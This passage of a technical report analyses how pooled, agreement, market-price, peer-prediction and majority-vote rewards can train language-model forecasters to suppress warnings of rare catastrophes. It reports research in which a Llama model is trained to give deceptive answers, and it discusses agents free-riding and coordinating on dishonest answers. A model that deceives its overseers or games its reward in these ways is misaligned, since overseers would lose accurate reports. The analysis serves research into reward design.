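If an overseer trains several models on one pooled score, each can benefit from another's research. Diekmann (1985) analysed the general problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but volunteering is a burden, so everyone would prefer that someone else did it.

Suppose that each of n models gains B if at least one of them studies the tail, and that studying costs C. If each model skips the research with probability x, a model that studies gets B − C, and a model that doesn't gets B(1 − xⁿ⁻¹). In the equilibrium where all the models behave alike, these are equal, so

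xⁿ⁻¹ = C/B,

and the probability that nobody studies is xⁿ = (C/B)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, this is 6% for two models and 21% for ten. With ten models, each studies only 14% of the time. Adding more models pushes the probability that nobody studies toward 25%.

These figures depend on who bears the cost and on what one informed model can achieve:

| Arrangement | Nobody studies: two models | Nobody studies: ten models |
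|---|---|---|
| Each model bears its own cost, and one is enough | 6% | 21% |
| The group shares all costs equally, and one is enough | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Each model bears its own cost and reports honestly in a linear pool | 0% | 100% |

If the overseer charges research costs to the whole group, a model that studies bears only C/n, and the problem almost disappears. In the last row, one honest model in ten moves the pooled forecast only a tenth of the way to the truth and gains 19% of the full benefit. This is less than the 25% cost, so no model has a reason to start studying. With two honest models, a model that studies alone gains 75% of the full benefit, and the other can then study without losing anything.

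Compensation lets one informed model in a pool of ten correct the pooled forecast by itself, but only if it knows that the others are copying the consensus. If two informed models each report 19.1%, the pooled forecast rises to 3.9%, which is as far above 2% as the consensus is below it. Their research then brings no gain under the Brier score.

The calculation also assumes that research takes every model the same effort and always succeeds, and that the models choose simultaneously without coordinating. Training repeats the game many times, so the models may settle into fixed roles, in which one always studies the tail and the rest copy. The probability that nobody studies would then be zero. Models that can see others' reports before they forecast may not need to do research. In an example from *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), one trader pays for a signal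 and announces a new price, and a second trader works out the truth from that price without paying.

Researchers have seen free-riding in teams of language models, where one agent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists it among five recurring failures. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces this laziness to the structure of the training loss in multi-turn conversations, and reduces it by measuring each agent's influence on the result. But a shared reward doesn't always produce free-riding. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward with no individual credit, and its agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. The paper also cites earlier work on the video game StarCraft in which team rewards alone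 did as well as methods that estimate each agent's contribution. These teams worked on shared tasks, where an idle agent may be easier to notice than a missing estimate of a 2% risk.

### What happens when networks train on their average

Early experimental evidence is discouraging. In the experiments by Jeffares and colleagues described above, networks trained on the group's loss learned to offset each other's errors and became less accurate as a group. Accuracy fell further for some designs than for ResNet-18. For example, the accuracy of a group of five SqueezeNet networks fell from 56.3% to 42.7%.

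Individually, the members also became poor classifiers, which suggests that scoring them as a group did not ensure that each learned the task well. Joint training also widened the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, so part of what the members learned to do together didn't carry over. For numerical predictions, Jeffares and colleagues prove that joint training is equivalent to training each member alone on a target shifted to offset the group's error. A forecaster that compensates for its peers is also aiming at a shifted target.

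A later experiment had the opposite result. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, decoded speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity. In most of their tasks, a person listened to an audiobook, and a network had to identify a speech sound or word from 10 or 100 recordings of it. One method averaged the recordings before giving them to the network. A second trained the network on single recordings and averaged its probabilities afterwards. A third averaged the network's raw scores, or logits, during training and computed the loss on the average, which amounts to pooled scoring with a logarithmic pool and the log score.

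Averaging during training did best in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings per group, its average accuracy across the 39 speech sounds was 64%, compared with 57% for averaged recordings and 11% for averaging probabilities afterwards. In the exception, the person imagined saying digits, and averaging afterwards reached 53%, compared with 42% for averaging during training.

The network's outputs for single recordings became much more extreme, as the theory of compensation predicts. On speech sounds, it gave its top choice an average probability of 66%, compared with 8% for the network trained on single recordings. Its calibration error on single recordings was 0.90, compared with 0.02 for the other network. On groups of ten, its error was the lower of the two, at 0.036 compared with 0.124.

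For the rarest third of the study's 39 sounds, with groups of ten, averaging during training identified 20% correctly, averaging the recordings identified 14.5%, and averaging probabilities after training identified none. So only pooling after training, which leaves each forecaster's incentives intact, lost the rare classes. But all three methods gave rarer sounds extra weight in the loss, and even the rarest sound had 605 training examples. The test also measured how often the network chose the right sound, not whether it would give a 2% event a probability of 2%.

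Özdogan and colleagues suggest that a network trained on single recordings gets little further correction once it classifies a recording confidently, while a network trained on the average keeps getting corrections until the whole group is right. Compensation in a logarithmic pool arises in the same way, since the reward keeps pushing the report up until the pooled forecast is right. Whether the extra correction made a network better informed or only more extreme varied by task. Accuracy on single recordings rose for speech sounds and for telling voiced from unvoiced sounds, but fell for words and imagined digits.

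The two studies disagree about why joint training sometimes fails. The group's loss equals the members' average loss minus a term for their diversity. Özdogan and colleagues argue that offsetting errors therefore bring no advantage, because if diversity rises while the pooled prediction stays the same, the members' average loss rises by the same amount. They suspect that the failures come from the particular networks and tasks instead. Their argument shows that the group's loss neither rewards nor penalizes offsetting errors, so these errors can still occur, and Jeffares and colleagues measured them directly.

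A difference in design may explain much of the conflict. The image classifiers were separate networks, so one could learn to overestimate while another underestimated. The speech decoder was a single network applied to each recording, so any constant bias would affect every recording equally instead of cancelling. Each recording also held fresh evidence about the same sound. Training on an average therefore looks safer when the pool consists of runs of one model on different sources than when it consists of separately trained models or a fixed market price.

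No published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster on its own report after shrinking that report toward a consensus, and measured its probabilities for rare events. Simulated questions would suit this test because researchers would know the true probabilities and could generate thousands of rare events. They could let the model choose whether to search, with a fixed penalty for searching, and record how often it searched as λ increased. If the analysis above is right, a model that reports honestly would stop searching on tail questions at a lower λ than on open ones, while a model that had learned to compensate would keep searching.

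## Rewards for agreeing with the consensus

An agreement reward rises as a model's report gets closer to the consensus. This creates the opposite incentive to pooled scoring, under which a model that disagrees with its peers earns more by pushing the pooled forecast toward its own belief.

### Mixing accuracy with agreement

Suppose that an overseer gives weight 1 − λ to accuracy and λ to agreement, and measures both by squared error. The reward is

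−(1 − λ)(r − y)² − λ(r − c)²,

and its expected value is highest at

r* = (1 − λ)b + λc.

In the running example, the best report is 1.05%. A linear pool would give the same figure for an honest report, but here the model does the averaging instead of the pool.

An overseer who knows λ and c can work backwards from 1.05% to 2%, so the lower report need not lose any information. The larger problem is that the model gains less by finding the information. Leaving out a term that no report affects, copying the consensus carries an expected penalty of (1 − λ)(b − c)², and the best report carries λ(1 − λ)(b − c)². The value of tail information is the difference,

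(1 − λ)²(b − c)².

The contrast with pooled scoring (Brier score, linear pool) grows with the weight on the consensus:

| λ | Best report, agreement reward | Best report, pooled scoring | Value kept, agreement reward | Value kept, pooled scoring with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.53% | 2.6% | 56% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.05% | 3.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.58% | 7.7% | 6% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.29% | 19.1% | 1% | 19% |

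A model that adjusts its report to compensate under pooled scoring keeps all of the value at each of these weights, but no report can recover the lost value under an agreement reward.

Research therefore stops being worthwhile at a much lower λ. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.00001 for researching a question, an honest model gained from tail research up to λ = 0.69 under pooled scoring, but gains only up to about 0.27 with an agreement reward. The remaining advantage still takes about 870 questions to detect, because the average gain and its random variation shrink by the same factor, whereas under pooled scoring it becomes easier to detect.

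If a model trains on a target that blends outcome and consensus equally, modeling the tail keeps 37% of its value under the log score, compared with 25% under the Brier score. The best report also depends on the direction of the KL penalty used to reward agreement. When the penalty is combined with the log score at equal weights, the best report is 1.05% if it measures the divergence from the consensus to the report, and 0.69% if it measures the divergence from the report to the consensus.

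### When only agreement counts

At λ = 1, the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. If the model knows the consensus c, its best report is c, and tail information can't increase its reward. If it doesn't know c, its best report is the consensus it expects, given everything it has found. Evidence of danger then raises its report only to the extent that it expects its peers to have seen the same evidence.

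*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check. The simplest, called output agreement, comes from a 2004 game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. In Lehmann's example, an expert who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because the other player will probably type that. Lehmann cites earlier theoretical work by Waggoner and Chen showing that such a scheme can at best collect common knowledge. A majority-vote reward creates a cruder form of the same incentive to give the answer others are likely to give.

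Proxy scoring weakens this problem by using a proper score to compare each report with an average of many reports. If a forecaster expects that average to be unbiased, given its own evidence, it maximizes its expected score by reporting its belief. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested the idea on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with outcome-based scoring when there were few questions. Lehmann also describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and others on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring and the Brier score improved people's accuracy by about the same amount compared with no incentive.

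That experiment is good evidence that rewarding agreement can motivate people to think about unlikely events. But the condition for honesty does not hold when only one model has found evidence of a risk. If that evidence supports a probability of 2%, and the model has information that its peers have not found it, the model will predict an average near 0.1%.

### Pooled forecasts as training labels

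An overseer can also use the pooled forecast q as a training label. This is the same q as in pooled scoring, but the overseer computes it from the model's previous report and holds it fixed, so the current report can't change it. The model therefore has no incentive to compensate and learns to output q.

Repeating this wears the warning away. If the consensus stays fixed, each round multiplies the gap between report and consensus by 1 − λ:

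| Round | Linear pool, λ = 0.5 | Logarithmic pool, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.58% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.15% |

Taking the median of the model's forecast and nine peers' forecasts would erase the warning in the first round. The value of tail information falls faster than the reported probability, because squared error depends on the square of the remaining gap. With the linear pool, a model that copies the consensus instead of the label loses 25% of the original 0.00036 in the first round, 6% in the second and under 2% in the third.

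This calculation assumes the model learns a general habit of shrinking its disagreements, since no overseer would train repeatedly on a single question. It also assumes the peers' forecasts stay fixed. If all ten models train on their equally weighted linear pool, their forecasts all move to 0.29% in one round and stay there.

Training partly on outcomes stops the decline in the reported probability. If outcomes get a tenth of the training weight in every round and the pooled label gets the rest, the reported probability settles where their effects balance, which is 0.45% in the running example. With half the weight on outcomes, it settles at 1.37%.

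*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that a model's own forecast from the question date adds nothing new as a training label, but a later forecast can, because more has happened by then. If an overseer lets the peers update their forecasts before computing the label, an early warning has time to spread.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known attempt to make rewards for agreement work on questions whose answers nobody will ever observe, such as how many people a policy would have saved. It divides skilled human forecasters into separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

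In their model, each forecaster receives a private signal of the true value, and more effort makes the signal more precise. Each forecaster wants to be close to both the truth and the others' average while putting in little effort. Because nobody has any other information, a forecaster's best guess of the others' average is the same as its best guess of the truth. It therefore reports its signal honestly, and larger rewards for agreement lead to more effort.

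That result depends on the absence of shared information. Suppose that everyone also sees some public evidence, such as a historical base rate, and that an honest forecaster would put a share w of its estimate on its private signal and the rest on the public evidence. If agreement has weight λ and accuracy has weight 1 − λ, and everyone uses the same strategy, the private signal gets only

k = (1 − λ)w/(1 − λw).

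With w = 0.5, the private share falls from 50% to 33% at λ = 0.5, 9% at λ = 0.9, and zero at λ = 1. This case is more realistic for tail risks because forecasters of rare events nearly always share a base rate. Human forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake, which would keep λ below 1. A model in training has no such tendency unless it carries over from earlier training or the overseer includes accuracy in the reward.

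Karger and colleagues illustrate the private-information problem with a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language and would do better to ignore it. They propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

The forecaster's best report depends mostly on whether the other team shares what it finds. Suppose the article is the evidence for the 2% catastrophe risk. If the team circulates it, the expected team median is about 1.99%, and the forecaster should report nearly the full risk. If the 50 people work alone, about five find it, the median stays at 0.1%, and the best report is 0.1%. Scoring against their mean instead would raise the best report only to 0.29%. Peer models that search separately and never see one another's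 findings are in the same position as the 50 people working alone.

Rewarding agreement can also encourage low effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three must match to win the prize, each answer is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone loses. The low-effort equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard and that hard work leads everyone to the same answer. The paper also recommends prizes for good explanations, visible contributions to team discussion and anonymous teams, which make it harder for friends to coordinate.

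### What the experiments found

Study 1 tested whether people would forecast as well when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, the second could win $100 for coming closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the control group could win $100 in a random draw. The superforecasters competed on accuracy.

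The table shows median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

| Group | Middle estimate | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score on the middle estimate (p = 0.40), and both beat the control. It did slightly worse than the Brier score on the full set of percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th (p = 0.03). Participants in the two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

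The percentile result can't show that the reciprocal group forecast the tails poorly, because the researchers measured the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome. A forecaster would get the best expected result on this measure by giving the same number for all five percentiles, which removes the tails. The reciprocal group could therefore have scored worse simply by giving wider ranges.

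Lehmann makes a different objection, that the participants were predicting experts rather than people like themselves. They probably assumed the experts were close to the truth, which makes the study a test of proxy scoring more than of reciprocal scoring. The objection also suggests that rewarding agreement is safest when the peers know more than the model does, whereas in the case of a lone warning the model knows more than its peers.

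In Study 2, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without 13 policies or policy bundles. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the middle estimates. The correlations were 0.60 at the 25th percentile and 0.74 at the 75th.

The forecasters agreed with one another, but their forecasts were too low. In August 2020 the median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters who expected more deaths would have been right to say so, but would have lost money for disagreeing. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said that they had always reported exactly what they believed.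 The other seven said that their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Agreement about existential risk

Outcome-based rewards can encourage forecasters to understate the risk of a disaster that would prevent them from being paid. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who estimates whether a firm will go bankrupt and is paid only if it survives. The adviser should report zero whatever the true risk, because there is no reward for correctly predicting bankruptcy. The same problem applies to forecasts of a global catastrophe and to prediction markets, since a trader who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect. The market price for such an event is therefore likely to be too low, and any model that learns to match that price is likely to underestimate the risk too.

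This is one reason why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival. Their plan pairs each long-run question with a second one about the other team's median forecast, which they call shadowing. Forecasters can learn within days how well they predicted the other team, even if the event is decades away. Karger and colleagues advise treating these scores warily and trusting them only where they help to predict objective indicators or reduce bias and noise. Shadowing also leaves more room for lone warnings than a single reward for agreement, because a forecaster can put the risk at 2% while predicting that the other team's median will be 0.1%.

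The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this approach between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports that the experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger adds that nobody yet knows how to elicit low probabilities well, so both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

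*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In a later project, which Karger describes in the same interview, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the risk from AI. The worried group put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. A reward for agreement would therefore teach a model very different probabilities depending on whose forecasts the overseer chose.

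The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. They differed on AI. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A model that copied the superforecasters here would have had an average Brier score of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for one that copied the experts. The three outcomes all reflect fast progress in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, but they still show that a respected consensus can underrate a change that people closer to the subject partly expect.

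Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that identified superforecasters used events that question writers judged 10% to 90% likely. They expect the benefit of such forecasting methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. An overseer who uses a skilled panel's forecasts as the target for an AI's forecasts of rare events is therefore relying on a track record that contains almost no such events.

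### Training language models on market prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained language models only to agree with prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, using the 512 questions with the highest trading volume. Each model read a question and a short summary of relevant news, then gave a probability. Its reward was the log score with the market price in place of the outcome, so a price of 60% counted as 60% of a "yes" and 40% of a "no".

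Levy used three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and treated the last 128 questions as the test. Higher scores mean closer agreement with the market:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | – |

The small models agreed with the market more closely than a much larger model that had no such training. But the training rewarded agreement with the market and the test measured the same thing, so the scores don't show whether the small models predicted events better.

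Levy chose prices because single outcomes are noisy. To measure the effect of this noise, he trained a model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward used the true answer, the model got about 75% right. When it rewarded only the correct answer format, the model got about 67.5% right. To imitate events that either happen or don't, the third version labelled a problem whose answer was 60 as "100" with 60% probability and "0" with 40% probability. Accuracy then averaged about 65%, slightly worse than when only the format was rewarded. In a separate experiment with real outcomes, the models learned to answer 50% to every question.

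These comparisons exaggerate the case against rewarding models on outcomes. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts the favoured probability, and says that this weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label*, described earlier, skipped that step and obtained large gains from outcomes alone, though it also used a bigger model and ten times as many questions.

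*Advancing Event Forecasting* bases the choice between prices and outcomes on how many similar events the training data contain. When there are few, a price is the better estimate of the underlying probability because a single outcome is so noisy. Outcomes become better as the number grows, because their noise averages out and the market's errors don't. In the running example, the average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of b(1 − b)/n, and the price has a squared error of (b − c)². Outcomes therefore become more accurate after about 54 similar questions, though even then a third of such sets would contain no catastrophe. If the market were at 1.5% instead of 0.1%, it would take about 780 questions.

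At low probabilities, training on market prices penalises reports of zero more consistently than training on outcomes, but it also penalises justified warnings. With the penalty capped at 5, as in Levy, a model trained on outcomes would receive the full penalty for reporting zero only if the catastrophe happened. A model trained on a market price of 0.1% would receive it every time. But a model that reports 2% against that price also loses 0.016 every time compared with copying the price, even if 2% is correct. Outcome training would favour the same warning by 0.041 on average, but it would take about 420 questions for that advantage to stand out from the noise. A developer who switches to prices to speed up learning therefore also trains the model out of correct disagreements faster.

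*Advancing Event Forecasting* recommends that developers who mix prices with outcomes put less weight on markets with few participants. It also suggests using a price from some time after the question date as the label. A later price can reward an early warning. If there is a 50% chance that traders will find the evidence and move the price from 0.1% to 2% before the overseer records it, the expected label is 1.05%, and the model keeps 25% of the value of tail information instead of none. The merger-arbitrage system described earlier uses later prices, though takeover news probably affects prices faster than evidence of an unprecedented disaster would.

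### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Peer prediction also compares a model with its peers but doesn't reward it for giving the same answer. It rewards an answer that makes the peers' answers easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of a peer's answer twice, with and without seeing the answer under evaluation. The score is

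log P(peer's answer | model's answer) − log P(peer's answer),

averaged over peers and experts. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who can't solve it has little chance of predicting the solution.

Peer prediction can reward a model for giving a minority warning. Suppose that evidence of danger exists on one question in twenty and that each model independently finds it 10% of the time. A given model then warns on one question in 200. If one model has found the evidence, a peer has a 10% chance of warning and a 90% chance of staying silent, so a reward for matching answers would favour silence nine to one. Under peer prediction, one model's warning implies that a peer is twenty times as likely as usual to warn. A model that has found the evidence therefore earns an average score of 0.21 by warning and about −0.01 by staying silent.

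If no peer ever finds the evidence, the peers' answers never vary and every answer scores zero, so the model is not penalised for warning but gains nothing by searching. Even in the favourable case, being able to find the evidence adds only about 0.001 per question on average, because the evidence rarely turns up.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, provided that the pool is large and the priors come from the same population. This version is harder to apply to rare events, because the required pool grows with how much one answer can change the probability of another and with how much the priors differ. If both can reach a factor of twenty, with two possible answers,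 the theorem requires about 4,400 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying. A model that suppressed every rare warning would lose only about 0.001 on average, so that guarantee is too loose to rule out suppressing them. The theorem doesn't apply if one prior gives an answer zero probability and another does not.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers to questions in mathematics, science, law and other fields. They then generated answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no one supplied correct answers. Asking a 7-billion-parameter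 model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

The method is less reliable when most of the peers are wrong. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasting depends heavily on knowledge of the world, and none of these tests involved estimating the probability of a future event.

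Lehmann describes a 2014 study by Gao and others that gives further reason for caution. Participants who repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more, while people on a fixed payment were more truthful. The fixed payment had an advantage because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. It would lose that advantage if participants first had to do research. Reinforcement learning repeats the game far more often than volunteers could, which gives models more chances to find a similar shortcut.

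## Reinforcement learning from votes and averaged ratings

A majority-vote reward changes how often a model gives each answer, even if the model never states a probability. The model answers each question several times, usually between 8 and 64, and earns a reward for every sample that matches the most common answer. Developers often call this method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on.

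### What a vote does to a 5% scenario

Suppose a developer asks a model how a banking crisis will end. The model describes a recovery in 95% of its samples and a collapse of the payment system in 5%. Recovery wins almost every vote, so it gets a reward of 1 and collapse gets 0.

Most versions of the method also subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence from that model. The policy with the best total multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so

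new odds of collapse = old odds × e^(−1/β).

With β = 0.5, the odds of 1 to 19 shrink by a factor of 7.4 to about 1 to 140, a probability of 0.7%. If the reference model stays fixed, further training doesn't change this probability. If the developer resets the reference to the newly trained model, a second round of training lowers the probability to 0.1% and a third to 0.01%.

Published penalties are much weaker than this. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient of 0.005. With a reward gap of 1, the best policy would divide the odds of collapse by e^200, a number with 87 digits. Training stops long before it reaches that policy, so whether a rare scenario survives depends more on the number of training steps than on the penalty.

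The vote only partly explains this. Suppose each sample instead received a reward of 1 for matching the actual outcome. In the running example, where the risk of catastrophe is 2%, samples that predict catastrophe would receive 0.02 on average and the others 0.98. With β = 0.5, training would lower the sampled share of catastrophes from 2% to 0.30%, compared with 0.28% under the vote. Both rewards share the flaw of the improper score in Neyman's example, which scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to whatever happened. The vote does additional harm when the majority is wrong. If catastrophe were actually the more likely outcome, outcome rewards would eventually push the model toward predicting it, while the vote would continue to suppress that prediction.

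### How a majority becomes unanimous

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1 if the penalty is small. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer. The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately and that the most likely answer wins every vote. The paper also notes that a model could win every vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

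That last assumption can fail when two answers are close and the model draws only a few samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that the runner-up wins. In one simulated question with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won in 30% of runs. Once either leader is clearly ahead, the reward widens the gap. If training can adjust each answer's log-odds separately, the chance that any trailing answer wins falls to zero as the training steps get smaller. In a real network, the answers share parameters. This can change which leader wins and, from some starting points, let a trailing answer win.

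Hwang and colleagues then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and called a question decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to a different winning answer. So luck in the early votes matters when answers start with similar probabilities, but a scenario that starts at 2% is too unlikely to win through such luck.

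Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, a common step described earlier, makes dissent more expensive. If a share v of the samples agrees, Chen and colleagues show that the normalized rewards are

√((1 − v)/v) for each supporter and −√(v/(1 − v)) for each dissenter.

A dissenting sample gets −1.3 when five of eight samples agree and −2.6 when seven do, while each of those seven gets only 0.4. The penalty in a group of G samples can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for eight samples and 7.9 for 64, although Chen and colleagues describe it as growing without bound as v approaches 1.

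Rare scenarios also rarely incur these penalties, because most groups of samples don't include them. Eight samples omit a 5% scenario 66% of the time and a 2% scenario 85% of the time. If all the samples agree, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. A rare scenario's probability therefore falls more and more slowly, and real training takes many steps to do what the formula above does in one.

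### Correct answers that disappear

In mathematics, researchers can check whether the answers that disappear during vote training were correct. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through vote training, with 64 samples per vote, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models solved 44.5% of problems both before and after training, learned to solve another 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%.

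The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it got worse on 53.8% and newly learned 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse on only 0.8%. Among the problems Llama ended up failing, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. Some of Llama's losses must have been partial, because its average accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and an overseer who watched only that average would have seen steady improvement.

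*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how voting can penalize correct answers. If 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer and 10 are correct, the 18 earn the reward and the 10 earn nothing. By the formula above, each correct sample has a normalized reward of −1.1.

They also measured how often at least one of 32 samples was correct, which shows whether minority answers are still available. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B had at least one correct sample for 77.5% of problems after training on votes and 92.5% after training on true answers, a difference of six problems. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was more extreme. After vote training, a single sample was right 49.5% of the time, and at least one of 32 was right for 50.0% of problems, so the other 31 samples added almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed almost no loss on 370 problems from MATH-500,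 with at least one correct sample for 93.0% of problems after training on votes and 93.2% after training on true answers.

### When voting helps

Vote training often improves a model's single answers because a capable model's most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually right. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave a correct single answer on AMC23 only 12.4% of the time, so even the run that removed nearly all the variety in the model's answers quadrupled its accuracy.

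Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Training without labels gave the Qwen models most of the improvement that training on true answers gives, but it gave Llama almost none. The improvement is also smaller outside mathematics. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) tested vote training on a model that handles images and text, and its scores on 17 benchmarks rose by only 0.59% on average. They note that votes are hard to count on open-ended questions because differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

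Votes from a different model can correct some errors that a model's own votes would reinforce. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained models together and rewarded each for matching another's majority answer. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 3.0% to 7.9% depending on the model, while a model trained on its own votes eventually collapsed in long runs. Before training, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family. They also kept disagreeing on more problems during training, which gave each model useful corrections. This is consistent with the advantage of peer panels in *LLMs as a Jury*, described earlier. But if the other model's most common answer is "recovery", a lone warning still earns no reward.

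Training on correct answers also makes a model's output more uniform. Zhang and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety in a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning on mathematics problems. Entropy was 0.150 before training, 0.065 after training on votes and 0.033 after training on correct answers. Less variety can be a sign of success when each problem has one right answer.

### Protecting minority answers

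Lin and colleagues propose minority-preserving sampling, which gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Used alone, it raised Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.5%. They also combined it with two other safeguards, one that shrinks rewards while the winning answer keeps changing and one that often skips questions where a contested answer has since become dominant. The three methods together reduced the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

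The quarter threshold excludes tail outcomes. With 64 samples, an answer needs 16 votes, but a 5% scenario gets about three and would reach 16 less than once in ten million groups. The rule also applies only while the winning answer changes often from step to step, which won't happen if one scenario has 95% of the votes.

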